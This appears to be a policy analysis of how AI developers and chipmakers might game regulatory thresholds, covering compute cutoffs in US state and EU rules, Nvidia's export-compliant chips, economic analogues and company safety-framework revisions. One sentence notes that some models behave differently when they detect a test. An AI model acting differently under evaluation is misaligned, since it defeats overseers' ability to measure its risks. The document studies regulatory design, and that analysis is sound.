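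President Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model in Epoch's data to pass that threshold, came out the following month. xAI probably didn't wait for the rule to end, because a model of that size takes months to train and prepare for release, so most of the work on Grok-3 must have happened while the order was in force. The simpler explanation for the timing is that nobody had enough chips for such a run much earlier.

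A forecast can also substitute for the missing curve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used trends in investment, chip prices and the length of training runs to project the number of notable models above 10^26. The projection was around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It does not account for developers avoiding thresholds, so a large shortfall would be a reason to look for gaming.

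A lower count of models above the threshold than forecast would not prove gaming, because the forecast is so uncertain. Epoch's cautious scenario gives about 10 models by 2027 and its aggressive one about 80. If 40 models would have crossed the threshold without gaming, but 20 developers each kept one below it, the remaining 20 would still fall well inside that range. Many models also have no compute figure. Epoch had figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023.

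### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The best-known case of a model using less training compute than its predecessor has a convincing commercial explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5.

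The wider pattern could be used to argue that developers are gaming the thresholds. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, yet most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25, so most of these models used less than about 6 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. Fivefold annual growth would have put them above 10^27 by the end of that period.

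Epoch thinks this happened because developers found a better way to spend their money. In training, a model first learns from a huge amount of data, then goes through later stages called post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on the first stage as on the rest. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more useful by training models to reason through problems. Epoch estimates that with these methods, developers can make the first stage about ten times smaller and get the same performance.

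In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million. If the $202 million version took 2 × 10^26 operations, and compute fell in proportion to cost, the $22 million version would take about 2.2 × 10^25. Training compute would fall from twice California's threshold to less than a quarter of it, even if the developer made no attempt to avoid the law.

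OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have required too many experiments and too much new training data at a time when OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and saw this as "a big disaster".

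These are outsiders' inferences, not statements from OpenAI, but OpenAI also seems to have had little motive to game the threshold. If it had already trained one model above 10^26, it was already a frontier developer under California's definition, whatever it released next. Keeping GPT-5 below the threshold would have exempted OpenAI from little more than a release report on that model. OpenAI released GPT-5 before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, although the bill already contained the threshold.

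Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of the increase went on experiments, and the EU's counting rules exclude experiments that improve a model only through what its developers learn from them. A company can therefore become much better equipped while the official compute totals for its models fall, which weakens the threshold even if nobody intends it.

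Epoch expected the decline to be temporary, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. If efficiency explains the drop, total compute should rise again once the improvements that need little compute run out, whereas developers who are deliberately staying under a threshold should keep doing so even when more training would be worth the cost.

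### Rules against splitting and borrowing compute

The first version of New York's RAISE Act included a safeguard against one obvious method of gaming, distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. The legislature later removed this safeguard.

The version that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 also treated the smaller model as a frontier model if the larger one was a frontier model and the smaller one's compute cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24, so the clause covered models trained with as little as a twentieth of the compute that the main definition required.

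The clause applied only to "supervised learning", in which a model learns from examples of correct answers, so a developer might have argued that reinforcement learning guided by a larger model fell outside it. It also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a company could have said that its model was somewhat worse at most things, even if it was just as good at hacking.

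The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole article and left the clause out. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to DWT.

Like SB 53, the replacement adds later training to the original total, so developers can't stay under the threshold by dividing a run into stages. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and then improves it with another 3 × 10^25, the model has passed 10^26. A distilled model can escape this rule because it may be a new model rather than a modified one. If a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to teach one that takes 5 × 10^25, the amended law covers only the larger model, whereas New York's first text would have covered both.

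The loss matters most when a second company distills the larger model, because that company has no duties unless it trains a frontier model of its own. The first company still has duties for the larger model.

Europe's rules have more detailed defences against gaming. The European Commission (2025) requires developers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a new model. A model that combines the weights of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each therefore has a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, even though each original model is below it. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. Developers must also document their assumptions, which investigators can then check.

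In the Commission's consultation draft, a large update by a model's own developer could count as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the threshold amount, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. This might have let a developer argue that the count of operations should start again. The Commission tightened the rule in the final guidelines. Orrick notes that everything the original developer does after the first large training run now belongs to the same model.

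The guidelines have other gaps. Like New York's amended law, they leave out the compute used to train the larger model in distillation. They also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer that spends 200 units of compute on generating samples and 60 on training could reduce its official total from 260 to 60 by publishing all the samples. This would give competitors the same data, so it would rarely be worthwhile except close to the threshold.

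The EU's simplification of the AI Act in July 2026 appears to have left these rules unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes changes such as later deadlines for high-risk systems, but none to how developers count training compute.

Compute at the time of use is the largest gap in both systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing laws and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to compute used afterwards. A developer could therefore stay under a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it think for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 for ordinary models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would catch many more models, including some harmless ones, and regulators would have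 to define which kinds of training qualify. The paper also notes that many ways of using more compute plateau, so extra thinking time can't make up for every reduction in training.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so a developer cannot rule out designation by keeping its total below that number. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations. The Commission would first have to accept that a model for designing proteins is general-purpose, which is doubtful. That obstacle would not arise for a chatbot whose training stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would need evidence that the chatbot was among the most capable models, regardless of why the developer stopped there.

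### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed.

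Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a data rate of exactly 600. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a data rate of 400. It also lowered the data rate of its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Data rate, gigabytes a second | Position under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Needed a licence |
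| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Needed a licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free to export |

The restriction applied only to chips that reached the thresholds for both processing score and connection speed. The H800's processing score was more than three times the threshold, but slowing its connection was enough to exempt it. SB 1047 had the same weakness once an amendment replaced "or" with "and" between its compute and cost tests.

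When Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, it said openly that the chip met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. Designing a chip to stay within the limit was lawful, and a clear numeric rule encourages it. Whether it was gaming depends on the rule's purpose. Nvidia complied if Commerce wanted to slow the connections between chips in China, but the redesign left much of the danger in place if the goal was to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

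In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for data rates, because chips that passed it were still useful for training large models, and restricted any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more. It also added a measure of "performance density", which divides the score by the area of the chip. The department said this would stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system, and prevent other workarounds.

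Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368. The new rule controlled chips of its density starting at 2,400, so the H20 was 1.3 percent below the cutoff. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that enabled AI, she would "control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and later that year it agreed to allow sales again on new terms.

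Chips are much easier to fit to a limit than AI models are. An engineer can set a chip's connection speed exactly, and the chip still works almost as well for most purposes. The evidence is also so clear because Nvidia publishes its specifications. A developer that trained a model with 98.7 percent of 10^26 operations could choose not to disclose the figure.

The federal government could also respond faster than California can. The Commerce Department rewrote its rule about a year after issuing it and did not need new legislation, which California would need to change its compute threshold.

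### French firms, Japanese cars and American banks

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up staff committees and share profits. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number with just under 50 employees. From the distribution of firm sizes, they estimated that the laws were as costly to firms as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of national output, mainly because wages did not fall enough to offset the cost.

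In 2022, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared tax records, in which firms state their own size, with payroll records. The pile-up of firms just below the cutoff was much smaller in the payroll data, which suggests that some firms under-reported their staff in the tax records. AI developers also estimate their own compute, and the EU allows a 30 percent margin of error, so developers near the 10^25 threshold could under-report in a similar way.

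Japan's fuel-economy standards set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets changed in steps, so engineers could cheaply move a car into an easier class by adding a little weight. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. The standards therefore encouraged heavier cars, which use more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash.

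After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act placed heavier duties on American banks with assets above $10 billion, and further duties on those above $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the distortion in bank sizes around these thresholds to estimate the rules' cost. They found that the cost was substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A company may complain about a threshold and still decide that crossing it is worthwhile.

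In all three cases, the strength of the response depends on how burdensome it is to cross the line and how hard it is to stay below it. A developer that crosses California's compute threshold with revenue below $500 million has only the basic reporting duties. It would make no sense for most companies to give up a tenth of a training run to avoid them.

The heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, but a fast-growing company is unlikely to turn away customers to stay below that. It might be more tempted to move sales into another company, which is why both states count affiliates' revenue together. Gaming is most likely at the European threshold, because passing it brings demanding testing and security requirements, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover.

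### Company thresholds that changed close to a release

Companies can also move their own cutoffs. The table lists changes that AI developers made or announced shortly before a release, and any explanations they gave.

| Change | Nearby release | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, the next day | The framework should cover only severe harm that meets set criteria |
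| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves its stricter security standard must stop, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Recorded in the policy's change log as a change in scope |
| Anthropic drops its undecided cyber category, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The category had no settled threshold |
| Anthropic clarifies its threshold for AI research and says it will probably reword one for weapons, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, the same month | Readers found the first unclear, and a literal reading of the second covered too many existing models |
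| OpenAI says it is rewriting its framework, August 2026 | Its account of Astra, two weeks later | The old text no longer fitted its systems |

The dates alone are weak evidence. If a company released something important every month, a policy change on a random day would have almost an even chance of falling within two weeks before a release. Companies also have an innocent reason to revise a policy shortly before a release, since they discover unclear wording when they try to apply it to a new model.

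OpenAI's April 2025 change on persuasion probably did not alter what the company had to do. Its earlier models had reached only a medium level for persuasion, and the old framework allowed the release of models at that level. The same revision added a more worrying provision that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

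Anthropic's change in May 2025 had a more direct effect. The company relaxed its own stricter standard when that standard was about to become binding for the first time, with Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, publicly criticised the timing. Anthropic may have been right, though, that few organisations can stop a skilled employee from stealing data.

The cyber category is harder to judge. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic had never settled on a threshold for it, so no binding requirement disappeared. But two months later, the company had no written threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

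The April 2026 case comes closest to reinterpreting a threshold to fit a model, because Anthropic relied on what it had meant by its upper weapons threshold rather than on the literal wording. But Anthropic disclosed the problem in its own assessment, which a company trying to hide a change would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite offers some evidence against gaming, because the company still placed Astra at the highest level of its existing cyber threshold while the rewrite was under way.

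State laws would make companies disclose such changes, but perhaps too late. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that a company in California has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change, and New York gives large developers the same period. A company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The EU's Code of Practice allows only five business days.

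A threshold based on tests can also fail when the company isn't trying to game it, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

### Whether a company can game a harm cutoff

The severity cutoff is much harder to game than a compute threshold, at least through the design of the model. A developer controls how long it trains a model, but it can't plan for an accident to injure exactly 50 people, because the number depends on circumstances such as how many patients are in a hospital when its equipment fails. A developer that limits how many computers its agents can reach may keep the damage from a future accident below $1 billion, but this is a good result because the accident is smaller.

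The estimate of the harm is easier to influence than the harm itself. After a cyberattack, someone must decide which losses were property damage, whether each injury was serious, and whether the events formed a "single incident". A developer would prefer to interpret all three terms narrowly. Its opponents may have reason to exaggerate, since a higher figure benefits a victim who is claiming on insurance or suing. Courts can compare the two sides' evidence, but under SB 53 the developer first decides whether it has anything to report.

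Estimates made before an accident leave even more room for discretion. The $67.9 billion of added cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues calculated depends on their starting figure of $500 billion in yearly losses worldwide. They also mention the $16.6 billion in losses that people and businesses reported to the FBI in 2024. If a company started from that figure and the added harm shrank in proportion, its estimate would be about $2.3 billion.

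To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, the company would have to prevent about 98.5 percent of the dangerous use under the first estimate, but only about 56 percent under the second. Anterola and colleagues warn that reported losses would substantially understate the harm. But SB 53 does not specify which kind of figure developers must use, so a company could choose the lower one and cite the FBI as its source.

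From 2004, China's central government set each province yearly ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding one could harm the careers of the officials responsible. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that far fewer provinces reported totals just above their ceiling than just below it. Real accidents would not drop off so sharply at an administrative limit, so they concluded that officials had probably manipulated the figures.

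Fisman and Wang could detect this because every province had to report its deaths, even when the total was far below the ceiling. California will collect no comparable data on AI. A developer that estimates the damage from an attack at $950 million, with no injuries, may never have to tell the state how it reached that figure.
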